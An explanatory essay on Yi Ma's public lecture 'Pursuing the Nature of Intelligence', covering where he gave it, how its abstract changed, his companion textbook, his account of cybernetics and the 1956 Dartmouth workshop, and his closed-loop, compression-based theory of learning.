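# Yi Ma's public lectures on the history and nature of intelligence

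## The lectures: where Ma gave them and how they changed

"Pursuing the Nature of Intelligence" is a public lecture by Yi Ma, a computer scientist at the University of Hong Kong and a visiting professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He has given it at universities and machine-learning conferences since January 2025. In it, Ma traces the scientific study of intelligence back to cybernetics, the 1940s research programme on control and communication in animals and machines. He also argues for defining intelligence as the ability to gain and correct knowledge, where knowledge is what a system has learned and stored up to a given time. By this definition, a library holds a great deal of knowledge but has no intelligence. Ma then applies the definition to today's AI systems.

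### Ma's background

Ma came to AI from control engineering and mathematics. He earned bachelor's degrees in automation and applied mathematics at Tsinghua University in 1995 and a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley in 2000, according to the biography on New York University's page for his *Pursuing the Nature of Intelligence* (2025). Automation, as Chinese universities teach it, is largely about engineering machines that regulate themselves, so the lecture's vocabulary goes back to his student days.

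Ma built his reputation in computer vision, the field that tries to get machines to interpret images. He won the David Marr Prize, a leading award in the field, in 1999. He taught at the University of Illinois from 2000 to 2011, managed the visual computing group at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing from 2009 to 2014, and was a dean at ShanghaiTech University until 2017. He joined the Berkeley faculty in 2018 and moved to Hong Kong in 2023, where he directs the School of Computing and Data Science. He also co-wrote textbooks on three-dimensional vision and on the analysis of high-dimensional data. The two subjects are related because recovering a building's shape from photographs means finding a few numbers that account for millions of pixels. In his later work, Ma studies how a machine could do the same with any kind of data.

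According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), the textbook Ma wrote with three co-authors, the research behind the lecture began in 2018. One of its grants, from the US Office of Naval Research, already had "closed-loop" in its title. So when Ma tells audiences what the field has missed, he is also arguing for his own research programme.

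### Four terms

Feedback means using the measured result of an action or prediction to adjust the next one. A thermostat measures the temperature of the room, compares it with the setting, and turns the heating on or off. An oven timer has no feedback, so it runs for the set time even if the cake is burning. Engineers call the thermostat a closed-loop system and the timer an open-loop one, and Ma applies both terms to AI.

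A large language model is a neural network (in effect, a formula with billions of adjustable numbers) that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In pre-training, the first stage of making one, developers run the network over an enormous body of text. At each point, a program compares the network's prediction with the fragment that comes next and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. A kind of error correction therefore continues throughout pre-training. The numbers in the model people then talk to normally stay fixed until its developer trains it again.

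The last term, data distribution, describes which data are likely and which are not. A black-and-white photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, for example, is a list of a million numbers, or geometrically, a point in a space of a million dimensions. Picking those numbers at random almost always produces static. Pictures of real things occupy an extremely thin part of that space, because the world can vary in far fewer ways than the pixels can. Turning a mug on a table changes nearly every pixel of the mug, but a single number, the angle, accounts for all of those changes. Ma calls this kind of regularity low-dimensional structure. Buchanan and colleagues hold that almost all of modern machine learning comes down to finding such structure and turning it into a compact description, which they call a memory, or knowledge.

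### The record of talks

Ma gave an earlier talk under a different title, *The Past, Present, and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, to Oregon State University's AI seminar over Zoom on Friday 13 October. The announcement has no year on it, but 13 October fell on a Friday in 2023, the year Ma moved to Hong Kong. In the abstract he argued that one objective, a compact and structured representation of the world, explains the main designs of deep network, including the transformer, which large language models use. He added that networks alone would not be enough, and that a system that learns correctly by itself also needs ideas from coding theory, optimisation, feedback control and game theory. This, he wrote, "connects us back to the true origin of the study of intelligence". At an event in Hong Kong the same year, Ma (2023) gave a talk with much the same abstract, titled *The Past, Present,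 and Future of Intelligence* and subtitled "from Artificial to Natural".

Ma used the current title for a talk in Beijing on 12 January 2025. The only record of it is a translated summary, which is good enough to show the order of his argument but is a poor guide to his exact words. Ma (2025) spoke at Peking University on 14 March, and the only record of that talk is the notice and its abstract.

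Ma gave the talk to its most prominent audience in April, as an invited speaker in Singapore at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in machine learning. He spoke at 2 p.m. on Friday 25 April, though ICLR's schedule lists Ma's *Pursuing the Nature of Intelligence* in Pacific time, at 11 p.m. on Thursday the 24th. There is a video of the talk. Ma then flew to New York, where he had a 45-minute slot on 29 April at a workshop on self-supervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data, according to the programme of the Simons Foundation's *Self Supervised Learning* (2025). The foundation also hosts an undated video of Ma's *Pursuing the Nature of Intelligence*, almost certainly from that morning. He spoke at New York University on 30 April as the guest of Saining Xie, and gave an electrical engineering seminar at Columbia on 1 May, hosted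 by John Wright (Ma, 2025). On 1 August he spoke at Purdue University in Indiana (Ma, 2025).

Ma gave the lecture at the Berkeley electrical engineering and computer science colloquium on 6 May 2026, and it was recorded. The next venue was the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which met in Seoul from 6 to 11 July, according to Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026). ICML's page for Ma's *Pursuing the Nature of Intelligence* has an abstract but no session or day. The most likely slot is a workshop on deep generative models, the systems that produce images, video and text. The FDGM Workshop's page, *FDGM ICML2026* (2026), lists Ma among seven confirmed invited speakers and gives 10 or 11 July as the expected date. One of the workshop's organisers, Peng Wang, is a co-author of Ma's textbook, and another, Qing Qu, contributed a section to it. Invited speakers there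 had thirty minutes, compared with an hour at Columbia and Purdue, which would fit the phrase "if time permits" in the ICML abstract.

Ma's lectures were separate talks rather than a series. Different hosts invited him to seminars, colloquia and conference sessions, and he gave the latest version of the same talk at each one.

Ma gives his argument at greater length in an interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, which the University of Hong Kong's *Prof. Yi Ma Featured on Machine Learning Street Talk* (2025) summarised on 14 December 2025. The show notes on PodRocket's *The Mathematical Foundations of Intelligence* page link to his slides, the ICLR video and a transcript. The transcript is useful for finding a passage, but software produced it, so the video remains the authority on what he said.

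### What changed in the abstract

Ma used the same abstract, word for word, at Peking University, ICLR, New York University and Columbia. He revised it for Purdue and again for Seoul, but left the opening sentence, on the "levels and mechanisms of intelligence", unchanged.

| | March to May 2025 | August 2025 (Purdue) | July 2026 (Seoul) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of four stages | artificial intelligence | artificial intelligence | scientific intelligence |
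| Kind of framework | mathematical | mathematical | theoretical |
| What Ma sets out to explain | the practice of deep learning | the practices of deep learning, "deductively" | the practices of deep representation learning, "deductively" |
| Starting point | compressive encoding and decoding of data | the pursuit of low-dimensional distributions | the pursuit of low-dimensional structures in data distributions |
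| What the explanation yields | limitations of current practice | limitations of current deep architectures | capabilities and limitations of current deep architectures |
| Goal | systems with true intelligence | systems with true intelligence | true intelligence, "at least at the level for a predictive and generative memory" |
| Closing offer | none | none | new work on intelligence in the physical world, if time permits |

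The Purdue changes are about method. In the spring Ma explained deep learning through compression, in which a network encodes data into a shorter description and then decodes it. By August he was presenting the search for low-dimensional structure as a first principle and deriving the networks from it. The word "deductively" is pointed because Buchanan and colleagues contrast their deductive approach with the field's usual practice, which they call largely inductive and trial-and-error, although they also call the two complementary.

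The Seoul changes matter more for understanding Ma's view of AI. The first three of his four stages are learning by a species over generations (phylogenetic), by an individual in its lifetime (ontogenetic) and by a community through language (societal). In 2025 the fourth stage was artificial intelligence, which suggested that the machines of the past decade continued the sequence. In 2026 the fourth stage is science, the making and testing of abstract theories, and AI has no stage of its own. If anything, this lowers the standing of current AI systems, since Ma can now ask which of the four stages they have reached.

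The word "capabilities" is a small concession that current AI systems can do things that need explaining. In 2025 Ma promised to reveal the "true nature hence limitations" of current practice, and the "hence" made it sound as though understanding these systems meant seeing what they cannot do. Under the new wording, his own theory has to account for their successes as well as their failures. Ma gives no reason for the change. The progress of AI in the intervening year is an obvious possibility, but the textbook may be enough to explain it, because its second version has new sections on why several popular methods work, including CLIP, which learns from images paired with text.

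Ma scales back his claims most in the last sentence about intelligence. In 2025, a listener could take him to be offering, without qualification, a route to true intelligence. In 2026, he offers a route to "at least" a memory that can predict what comes next and generate new examples of what it has stored, which leaves the larger ambition open. Taken strictly, this wording is awkward because Ma insists elsewhere that stored memory and intelligence are different things. He probably means a system that can build and correct a memory of the world but not invent theories about it. The University of Hong Kong's summary of the December interview had a similar qualification: intelligence is about building a memory or world model, "at least the kind shared by animals and humans".

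Ma also kept some of his wording. In March 2025 he wrote of "seemingly dramatic advancements" in machine intelligence, and "seemingly" was still there sixteen months later. He still closes with the difference between knowledge and intelligence, and still describes true intelligence as something to be developed. The Oregon State abstract named feedback control as a necessary ingredient of autonomous intelligence, but none of the later abstracts, from 2025 and 2026, contains "feedback" or "closed loop", even though error correction is central to Ma's definition. The nearest equivalent is a promise of "more complete" learning systems.

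The abstracts are limited evidence of how the lectures changed. They are written to attract an audience, speakers reuse them from one talk to the next, and Ma may well have been saying in 2025 what he didn't write down until 2026.

### The textbook and the course

The written counterpart of the lecture is "Learning Deep Representations of Data Distributions", a free online textbook for advanced undergraduates and beginning graduate students. Sam Buchanan, Druv Pai, Peng Wang and Ma released it on 18 August 2025, seventeen days after the Purdue talk, and taught a course from it at the University of Hong Kong that autumn. In the Ma Lab's *Preface to Version 2.0*, they write that the course and comments from colleagues, assistants and students showed them where they needed to revise and expand the book.

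Version 2.0 is dated 1 March 2026 and has a new title, "Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning", with the alternative title "A Mathematical Theory of Memory". "Memory" rather than "intelligence" fits the narrower scope of the Seoul abstract, and the preface explicitly describes the book as a first attempt at a mathematical theory of intelligence "at the level of learning empirical knowledge as memory". The authors keep the source and its version history on the code-sharing site GitHub and invite readers to contribute. The text therefore keeps changing between numbered versions, so a quotation from it needs to specify the version.

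The book is far more technical than the lecture. It starts with classical statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which data vary most. Later chapters derive the layers of modern networks as successive steps of compression. The longest list of additions in Version 2.0 covers applications to images, three-dimensional objects, human movement and language. Two chapters bear directly on what Ma tells general audiences. Chapter 6 covers how a system can check its memory against what it has observed. Chapter 9, on open problems, has a rewritten classification of the levels of intelligence, in which Ma and his co-authors try to separate what they believe they have understood from what they have not.

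## How Ma tells the history of intelligence, cybernetics and AI

Ma starts his history about four billion years ago, with the first living things. In *An Informal Introduction*, the textbook's opening chapter, he and his co-authors argue that life can last only in a partly predictable world, and that survival has therefore always depended on learning regularities and retaining them. They call that ability intelligence and divide its history into four stages. They take the first two, phylogenetic and ontogenetic, from the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and add the societal and scientific stages themselves.

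### The four stages

In the closing chapter, *Open Problems and Directions about Intelligence*, they compare the stages by where the knowledge sits, what it consists of and how it improves:

| Stage | Store | Contents | Means of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylogenetic | DNA | genes | reinforcement |
| Ontogenetic | neurons, the brain | memory | error feedback |
| Societal | natural languages | empirical knowledge | trial and error |
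| Scientific | mathematical abstractions | scientific facts | theorising and falsifying |

In phylogenetic learning, the species learns, but its individual members hardly do. Genes mutate at random, organisms with harmful mutations tend to die before they reproduce, and the survivors pass on their DNA. In machine learning, "reinforcement" means learning from rewards and penalties, which here are food and death. Phylogenetic learning works, but it is very slow, and enormous numbers of organisms die in the process.

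Ontogenetic learning, which happens within an individual's lifetime, became possible with the nervous system, which appeared in worm-like animals 550 to 600 million years ago. An individual could now form expectations, notice when they were wrong and adjust them. Error feedback carries more information than reward and penalty. An archer who sees the arrow land a foot to the left knows which way to adjust and roughly by how much, but one who hears only "hit" or "miss" has to guess what to change.

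Language let a community pool what its members had learned and pass it on, so texts came to do for societies what DNA does for species. In the December 2025 interview on Machine Learning Street Talk, Ma cites traditional Chinese and Indian medicine, where people tried things for centuries and recorded what worked.

In Ma's account, scientific intelligence is two to three thousand years old. It began when people started to invent concepts they could not have got from observation, and to test theories by deduction and experiment. His favourite example is parallel lines. Nobody has observed that two lines never meet, because nobody can follow a line to infinity. A theory's consequences may also turn out to be false, and the theorist then has to give something up. This is what "falsify" refers to in the table. Ma says in the interview that he does not know what happened in the human brain to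 make scientific intelligence possible.

Ma and his co-authors add that feedback has become more frequent and efficient from stage to stage. That is plausible for the step from genes to brains. It is less clear for the next step, since trial and error is cruder than error feedback, and Ma himself likens premodern medicine to the evolution of DNA. Language mainly gave people a much larger store of knowledge that outlived them. It is therefore safer to treat the four stages as an order of appearance than as a ranking of learning methods.

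The opening chapter also wrongly dates the emergence of *Homo sapiens* to about 2.5 million years ago, which is roughly the age of the genus *Homo*. The oldest known fossils of our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Yuval Noah Harari gives 2.5 million years for the genus in his popular history *Sapiens*, so someone probably confused the genus with the species. The error doesn't affect the argument, because Ma ties societal intelligence to speech, which the chapter dates to between 70,000 and 30,000 years ago.

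### DNA as a pre-trained model

Ma and his co-authors call DNA "nature's pre-trained large models". A genome and a trained language model both hold knowledge acquired before the individual animal or conversation began. Neither normally changes through use, so improvement has to wait for the next generation. People produce the next generation of language models by testing variants and keeping the ones that do well, which the textbook calls "artificial selection". In the interview, Ma says more bluntly that many groups try things without any principle, and the lucky ones survive and become popular. When students ask him what stage AI has reached, he tells them it is like early life.

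This describes fairly well how the industry moves from one model to the next, but it describes pre-training poorly. Mutations are random, whereas pre-training moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, so a language model is like DNA mainly after training has stopped. Pre-training uses error feedback, which the textbook's own table lists as the method of the second stage, and the text the network learns from is the written record of the third and fourth stages.

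Another difference, which supports Ma's argument, is that a model with fixed parameters passes on knowledge but not the ability to learn, while DNA passes on both. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte. That is far too little to list the brain's connections one by one, so much of what DNA passes on must be instructions for growing a brain that can learn.

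### Wiener and the 1940s

The modern part of the story begins with anti-aircraft guns. According to *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015), a shell could take twenty seconds to reach a plane's height, by which time the plane might be two miles further on. Gunners therefore had to aim at where the plane would be. Wiener, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed a machine that would predict this statistically from the plane's previous positions.

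Wiener published *Cybernetics*, subtitled "Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine", in 1948. Ma reads it as an attempt to say what a whole intelligent system needs, and complains that people now take it for a book about control. Such a system must measure, store and communicate information, correct its prediction errors, and make good decisions when someone else may be working against it. According to Ma, these needs led to information theory, feedback control and game theory, and the artificial neuron and the modern computer came out of the same programme.

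Ma acknowledges gaps in Wiener's work. According to the textbook, Wiener never explained how to put the parts together, and in 1961 he stressed that learning machines would have to cope with nonlinearity (effects out of proportion to their causes) but offered no workable way to do it. This is a fair reading of Wiener's ambitions, since the subtitle of *Cybernetics* refers to control and communication in animals as well as machines.

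Ma's account of who influenced whom is less reliable. He and his co-authors write that Wiener's movement influenced nearly all the pioneers of the decade, and that Wiener's programme inspired the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts to devise the artificial neuron in 1943.

McCulloch and Pitts treated a neuron as a switch that either fires or doesn't, depending on how many of its inputs are firing. A neuron with two inputs computes "A and B" if it fires only when both do, and "A or B" if it fires when at least one does. Networks of such switches can represent complicated logical statements. Abraham (2002), in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, a history of the collaboration, traces the idea to 1923, when McCulloch began looking for the smallest mental event, which he called a "psychon". Around 1929 he realised that the firing of a neuron could serve as one, but he lacked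 the logic to take the idea further. Pitts, a self-taught teenager, knew the logic and had been working on nerve circuits in Nicolas Rashevsky's mathematical biology group in Chicago. They met early in 1942 and finished the essay by the end of the year.

There is little sign of Wiener's influence in this history. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, notes that a community of biophysicists was already doing mathematical work on neural networks by 1943, and that what was new in McCulloch and Pitts's paper was the use of logic and computation. Pitts joined Wiener at MIT only in 1944, according to *Warren and Walter*, a memoir by a friend who helped draw the paper's figures. The memoir and Abraham's history disagree about the influence of Alan Turing, whose 1936 paper had defined computation using an imaginary machine. McCulloch later said that Turing's machine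 had inspired them, but the friend insists that neither man knew of it. The strongest support for Ma's account is a meeting in New York in May 1942, where McCulloch heard Wiener's collaborator Arturo Rosenblueth speak about feedback and purpose, though by then McCulloch had been thinking about his psychons for almost twenty years.

The case for Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is much better. In his 1948 paper, Shannon acknowledged a heavy debt to Wiener, whose wartime work treated communication as a statistical problem. Ma's textbook gives a weaker reason, that Wiener was the first to see that information is neither matter nor energy and that this led Shannon to his theory. Wiener's well-known sentence to that effect is in *Cybernetics*, published the same year as Shannon's paper. The two men later quarrelled over who had contributed what, according to *What's in a name?*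 (2024), a blog post on the naming of AI.

Game theory doesn't fit at all, because John von Neumann proved its central theorem in 1928, more than ten years before Wiener's wartime work. The theorem concerns two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It shows that if each player chooses moves at random with the right probabilities, one can guarantee winning at least a certain amount on average, and the other can guarantee losing no more than that same amount. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, a player who chooses each move with probability one third breaks even on average against anyone. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed this into a theory of economic behaviour in the 1944 book that Ma cites.

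The computer is a mixed case. Von Neumann used McCulloch and Pitts's neurons to describe the circuits in his 1945 design, but the US Army was paying for a machine to do calculations. A history column in Communications of the ACM describes the early computer as a thinking machine within "what was about to be branded as cybernetics". I think "branded" is the right word for Wiener's part in much of this, because he named and publicised a movement whose members had often arrived with their own ideas. In 1944, according to a *Chronology* of the field, Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch, Pitts and the computer builder Howard Aiken formed a Teleological Society to study communication and control in the nervous system. McCulloch then chaired a series of conferences on feedback in New York, which took the name "cybernetics" only after Wiener's book appeared.

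### Dartmouth, 1956

Ma and his co-authors write that around 1955 some ambitious young scientists wanted to escape the dominant cybernetics programme and make names for themselves. They took up Turing's challenge of imitating human intelligence and planned a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on the abilities that separate people from animals, such as abstraction, language and deduction. John McCarthy, the organiser, called the subject "artificial intelligence". In the interview, Ma calls the scientific stage "the true artificial intelligence" and says it was the subject of the 1956 proposal.

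McCarthy's recollections support part of this. In his 1988 review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he invented the term partly to escape association with cybernetics, whose "concentration on analog feedback seemed misguided", and to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. He also wanted a bolder name for the summer project after Shannon had insisted on a modest title, *Automata Studies*, for a collection the two were editing, and many of the papers that came in had seemed pedestrian to McCarthy.

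In the same review, though, McCarthy contradicts other parts of Ma's story. He once asked a panel of AI pioneers whether they had read Turing's 1950 paper early in their work, and none had. He also denied that the Dartmouth group was studying human behaviour, except for clues to how a machine might do a task. Marvin Minsky, another organiser, told him that Wiener and von Neumann had not influenced him but that Rashevsky, McCulloch and Pitts, who modelled neurons, had. These are memories from three decades later, and McCarthy had a stake in them, but documents from the time support them.

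The best of those documents is the proposal itself, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). Ma's textbook quotes its opening, about machines that use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. The proposal then lists seven topics: computers, language, neuron nets, the size of calculations, self-improvement, abstractions, and randomness and creativity. The entry on neuron nets cites McCulloch and Pitts. The entry on abstractions is about how machines could form them from "sensory and other data", which is close to Ma's own work.

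The four organisers also described what each of them wanted to do, and here the clean break more or less disappears:

- Shannon wanted to extend information theory to networks in which information flows in closed loops. He also proposed building models of the brain from the bottom up, starting in simple environments, and contrasted this with the usual talk of machines that prove theorems or play chess.
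- Minsky had already built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets, several years before the Perceptron, which Ma's textbook calls the first physical neural network. He now wanted one that would form a model of its surroundings and try out solutions there before acting.
- Nathaniel Rochester, of IBM, started from the idea that the brain builds little engines to predict what an action will lead to, and has to modify them when they get it wrong.
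- McCarthy wanted to study language. Trial and error between the senses and the muscles would never produce very complicated behaviour, he wrote, and had to move to a higher level, where it becomes making conjectures and testing them.

McCarthy's plan is very close to what Ma calls scientific intelligence. The other three plans would fit in a history of cybernetics. Shannon fits Ma's account especially poorly, because the textbook includes his portrait among the pioneers of the 1940s and then describes the Dartmouth group as breaking away from them. He was also 39, which makes him hard to describe as a young rebel.

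The summer itself was just as mixed. Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, reconstructs it from participants' notes. McCulloch came, and so did Julian Bigelow, who had worked with Wiener. Wiener is not on Ray Solomonoff's list of attendees. On 23 July the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby talked about his homeostat, a thoroughly cybernetic machine with four magnetic needles that stayed in the middle as long as the system was stable. When a needle swung over and hit its stop, the machine kept changing its own connections until it found a stable arrangement.

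AI turned away from brains and feedback during the workshop and after it. Minsky gave up neural networks for symbols and later said that Ray Solomonoff's ideas had changed his mind. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a program that proved theorems in logic, and their approach came to dominate the field. Ma is right about this shift, but he presents an outcome of the workshop as its purpose. Cybernetics may also not have been very dominant by then. Malapi-Nelson says it declined about a decade after it began in the early 1940s, and attributes the decline to theoretical tensions within cybernetics. In *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on unpublished archives, Kline (2011) calls the relationships between these fields "complex".

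Ray Solomonoff is awkward for Ma in another way, because he was at Dartmouth and is also one of Ma's intellectual predecessors. He spent the summer there writing about how a machine could predict the next items in a sequence, and later developed a theory that gives the most weight to the shortest descriptions of the data. Ma's textbook names him among those who worked out the role of predictable sequences in inference.

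### The "Renaissance of Cybernetics"

Ma tells this history in order to rename the present. People call the boom that began in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and his students had their success with deep networks, a renaissance of AI. Ma and his co-authors would rather call it the "Renaissance of Cybernetics". Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The researchers of the 1940s wanted to reproduce the intelligence of animals.
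2. The Dartmouth group wanted to reproduce scientific intelligence.
3. Deep learning recognises, predicts and generates, which animal brains also do.
4. So the achievements of the past decade belong to the programme of the 1940s.

The first premise is about right for Wiener but wrong for McCulloch, who said that his life's work came from a question he had asked as a student in 1917: "What is a number, that a man may know it", and what is a man, that he may know a number? This question is about mathematics, the top of Ma's ladder. Ma says in the interview that the pioneers were interested in "the animal level and the human level". The second premise is true of McCarthy and of the direction AI took afterwards, but it leaves out half of what the proposal contained.

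I think the third premise is the weakest, because of language. In the closing chapter, Ma and his co-authors count societal intelligence among the lower forms "largely shared by both animals and humans". But their table defines societal intelligence as knowledge stored in natural languages, which in their account only humans developed. A system that learns from text and writes it does something no other animal does, whether or not it can reason. It also uses language, which is the first aim listed in the Dartmouth proposal.

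Ma thinks that today's models lack mechanisms the cyberneticists already considered essential, above all the ability to correct themselves. If he is right, it is odd to speak of a renaissance, since feedback, the central idea of cybernetics, has not yet been revived. He could reply that he is comparing goals and tasks, and the textbook does say that the achievements are "closer to the objectives" of Wiener's programme. But then his claim would depend entirely on the contrast between two sets of objectives, which the 1955 proposal blurs.

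Zhu Jiaming (朱嘉明, 2026) interprets the same events differently in *AI歷史的重要里程碑*, an essay for the Dartmouth workshop's seventieth anniversary. Zhu finds three lines of research at the workshop, based on symbols, neural networks and feedback from the environment, and argues that they have now merged, with neural networks in the lead. Zhu's account, in which the past decade has carried out much of the Dartmouth programme with tools from the 1940s, fits the documents better than Ma's does.

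The history supports a more modest version of Ma's thesis. Neural networks and statistical prediction do go back to the 1940s, most of AI neglected them for long periods after 1956, and the recent successes came from returning to them. *Intelligence is not Artificial* makes a similar point, that neural networks might historically be better called cybernetics. Ma could make this case without claiming that Wiener inspired everybody else or that there was a rebellion at Dartmouth. But to infer from the history that current systems are only at the level of animals, he needs a sharp division between the two programmes, and there isn't one in the records. He would have to examine the systems themselves to show that they are only at that level.

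## Intelligence as learning from mistakes

Ma judges today's systems against his definition of intelligence, a test that doesn't depend on who founded which field. In the December 2025 interview on Machine Learning Street Talk, he defines intelligence as "our ability to revise our memory, to acquire new memory".

### The loop

The textbook's closing chapter, *Open Problems and Directions about Intelligence*, puts this into symbols. At time t, a system has a memory of which observations are likely, written p_t(x). It uses the memory to make a prediction, x̂_t, and then observes what actually happens, x_t. The error is

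e_t = x_t − x̂_t

and the system uses it to replace the old memory, p_t(x), with a better one, p_{t+1}(x). The minus sign is literal for a temperature or the brightness of a pixel. Nobody can subtract one word from another, so a language model's training program looks instead at how much probability the model gave to the word that came next.

A closed-loop system does all of this itself. An open-loop model may predict very well, but it has no mechanism for the last step, so someone outside has to notice the error and change the model.

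Suppose a system has learned that some quantity is 10, and the true value then shifts to 20. A frozen model goes on predicting 10. A learner that corrects half of its error each time quickly catches up:

| Prediction | Frozen model | Its error | Learner | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd | 10 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 3rd | 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 4th | 10 | 10 | 18.75 | 1.25 |

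After seven corrections, the learner's error is less than 0.1. The frozen model would have remained accurate if the value had stayed at 10, which is the point of the textbook's slogan that "open-ended models are for a closed world, however large".

The size of the correction matters, though. A learner that corrects its whole error gets to 20 in one step, but if its measurements are noisy, it also copies the noise. One that corrects twice its error jumps between 10 and 30 forever, and with any larger correction the errors grow. In 2022, Ma and two co-authors wrote that closed-loop systems are "inherently more stable and adaptive". They were right that these systems are more adaptive, but feedback doesn't inherently make a system more stable, and control engineers spend much of their time keeping it from making things worse.

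### Parsimony

The loop requires a system to correct its memory but doesn't specify what to put in it. *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* (Ma, Tsao and Shum, 2022) offers two principles to fill this gap. (Doris Tsao is a neuroscientist, and Heung-Yeung Shum is a computer scientist who worked with Ma at Microsoft.) The principle of parsimony is that a system should learn the simplest structure that makes the data predictable.

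To make "simplest" measurable, they use a quantity from information theory, the coding rate. Suppose a network has turned each observation into a short list of numbers, its code, and the codes are the columns of a table Z. The rate is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + αZZᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and the constant α depends on the number of codes and the precision required. The determinant, det, measures volume. Roughly, the formula counts how many small balls would fit into the region that the codes occupy, and the logarithm turns the count into bits. The result is the number of yes-or-no answers it takes to say which ball a code is in.

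If each code has only two numbers, the codes are points on a plane. If they spread equally in both directions, with αZZᵀ equal to 15 in each, the rate is ½ log₂ 16 + ½ log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If the same total spread lies along a single line, the rate is only ½ log₂ 31, or about 2.5 bits, because fewer balls fit along the line.

A low rate isn't the whole aim, since a system also has to tell things apart. Ma and colleagues therefore maximise the rate reduction, which is the rate for all the codes together minus the average rate for each class alone:

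ΔR = R(all codes) − average R(one class)

Suppose pictures of cats lie along one line and pictures of dogs along another at right angles to it. Each class takes about 2.5 bits to encode and the two together take 4, so knowing the class saves about 1.5 bits. If cats and dogs shared a line, knowing the class would save nothing. Maximising ΔR squeezes each class together and pushes the classes apart. The network has to keep the codes at a fixed length, because otherwise it could increase ΔR just by making all the numbers bigger.

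Ma doesn't want the shortest possible description of the data. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that would produce the data, and no general procedure can compute it. Even if one could, the program would look like random digits, which would not give a brain the searchable memory it needs.

His measure depends on a choice of precision, so a system can use parsimony to find the simplest description only after someone or something has decided how much detail matters. In the interview, Ma gives the example of eight dots in a row, which could be eight separate things or samples from a line. The dots stay separate if the balls are very small and join up if the balls are larger. When the interviewer asks how to set the size, Ma replies that the question took him almost thirty years to understand and that his group is still working out the different roles noise plays.

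### Self-consistency

A memory can be too simple. A classifier that gives every picture of a cat the same code is very parsimonious, but nobody could redraw a particular cat from that code. Self-consistency, the principle of how to learn, guards against this by having the system check that its memory can reproduce what it observed, and correct the memory where it can't. But Ma and colleagues also write that "having a photographic memory is not intelligence". Self-consistency is not enough alone, because a system that stored every picture whole would pass the check without having learned anything.

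The usual way to check a memory is to encode a picture, decode it and compare the result with the original, pixel by pixel. Ma's method, which *Closed-Loop Data Transcription to an LDR via Minimaxing Rate Reduction* (2021) set out, takes one more step:

1. An encoder turns the data x into a code z.
2. A decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂.
3. The same encoder turns the reconstruction into a second code, ẑ.
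4. The system compares z with ẑ, and the decoder changes so as to shrink the difference.
5. The encoder changes so as to bring out any difference that remains, and the cycle starts again.

The fourth step uses the rate reduction again to compare the original codes with the new ones, treating them as two classes. If knowing which class a code came from saves no bits, the system can't distinguish its memory from the original data.

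Ma argues that an animal has to compare codes rather than pictures because its brain has access only to signals from its senses, not to the world itself. An engineer can compare pictures because the original and the reconstruction are on the same computer. In the interview, Ma gives the example of a picture frame, which everybody believes is rectangular although hardly anybody has measured one. The brain has to put its prediction and its observation into the same internal form and compare them. He thinks this is how a cat corrects a movement after a single mistake.

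This can go wrong if the encoder ignores a feature such as colour. It will then give a red apple and a green one the same code, so it cannot detect when the decoder gets an apple's colour wrong. The fifth step is meant to prevent this. Buchanan and colleagues describe the result as a game in which the encoder acts as a sensor to detect discrepancies and the decoder acts as a controller to remove them.

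The game can only work if the data are simple enough. Suppose the real data vary in k independent directions and the reconstructions in another k. Together they need at most 2k directions, so if the code has more than 2k numbers, some encoder can preserve all the differences between the data and the reconstructions. If it has fewer, the encoder may lose some of them. This is why Ma says in the interview that low-dimensional structure is necessary for closed-loop learning.

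The argument works for flat structures such as lines and planes, and a proof establishes that the game has the right solution when the data lie on several of them. Real pictures lie on curved structures. Ma and colleagues described that case as an open problem in 2022, and in December 2025 Ma still said only that he believes the result holds in general. The experiments are encouraging but small. In one, a network learned from 50,000 tiny unlabeled photographs, and its codes fell into groups that matched the ten kinds of object in them.

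The same check can protect old memories. When the network learns a new class, it also decodes its codes for the old classes, encodes the results and requires the resulting codes to match the originals. Ma and colleagues report that a network of fixed size learned one class after another this way and forgot only gradually.

Closed-loop transcription is narrower than the loop that Ma starts from, though. In the transcription, x̂ reconstructs something the system has already seen, so the check tests only whether the memory is faithful to past data. To test whether the memory will also fit future data, the system has to predict something new and observe the outcome, as a cat does whenever it jumps to a shelf. The cat still makes the comparison inside its head, as Ma says, but it learns from the jump only because it finds out whether the shelf was where it expected.

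### From knowledge to general intelligence

Ma uses the loop to argue that nobody will reach artificial general intelligence just by building a model that has memorised everything. However much a model has learned, some of it may be wrong and some things will be missing. An open-loop model can't correct these errors and gaps itself, so it will fail when it encounters something its data didn't cover. The ability to revise is what carries over to new situations, and a system can have that ability whatever it currently knows. Ma concludes that the word "general" is redundant because intelligence is already general if it is built correctly.

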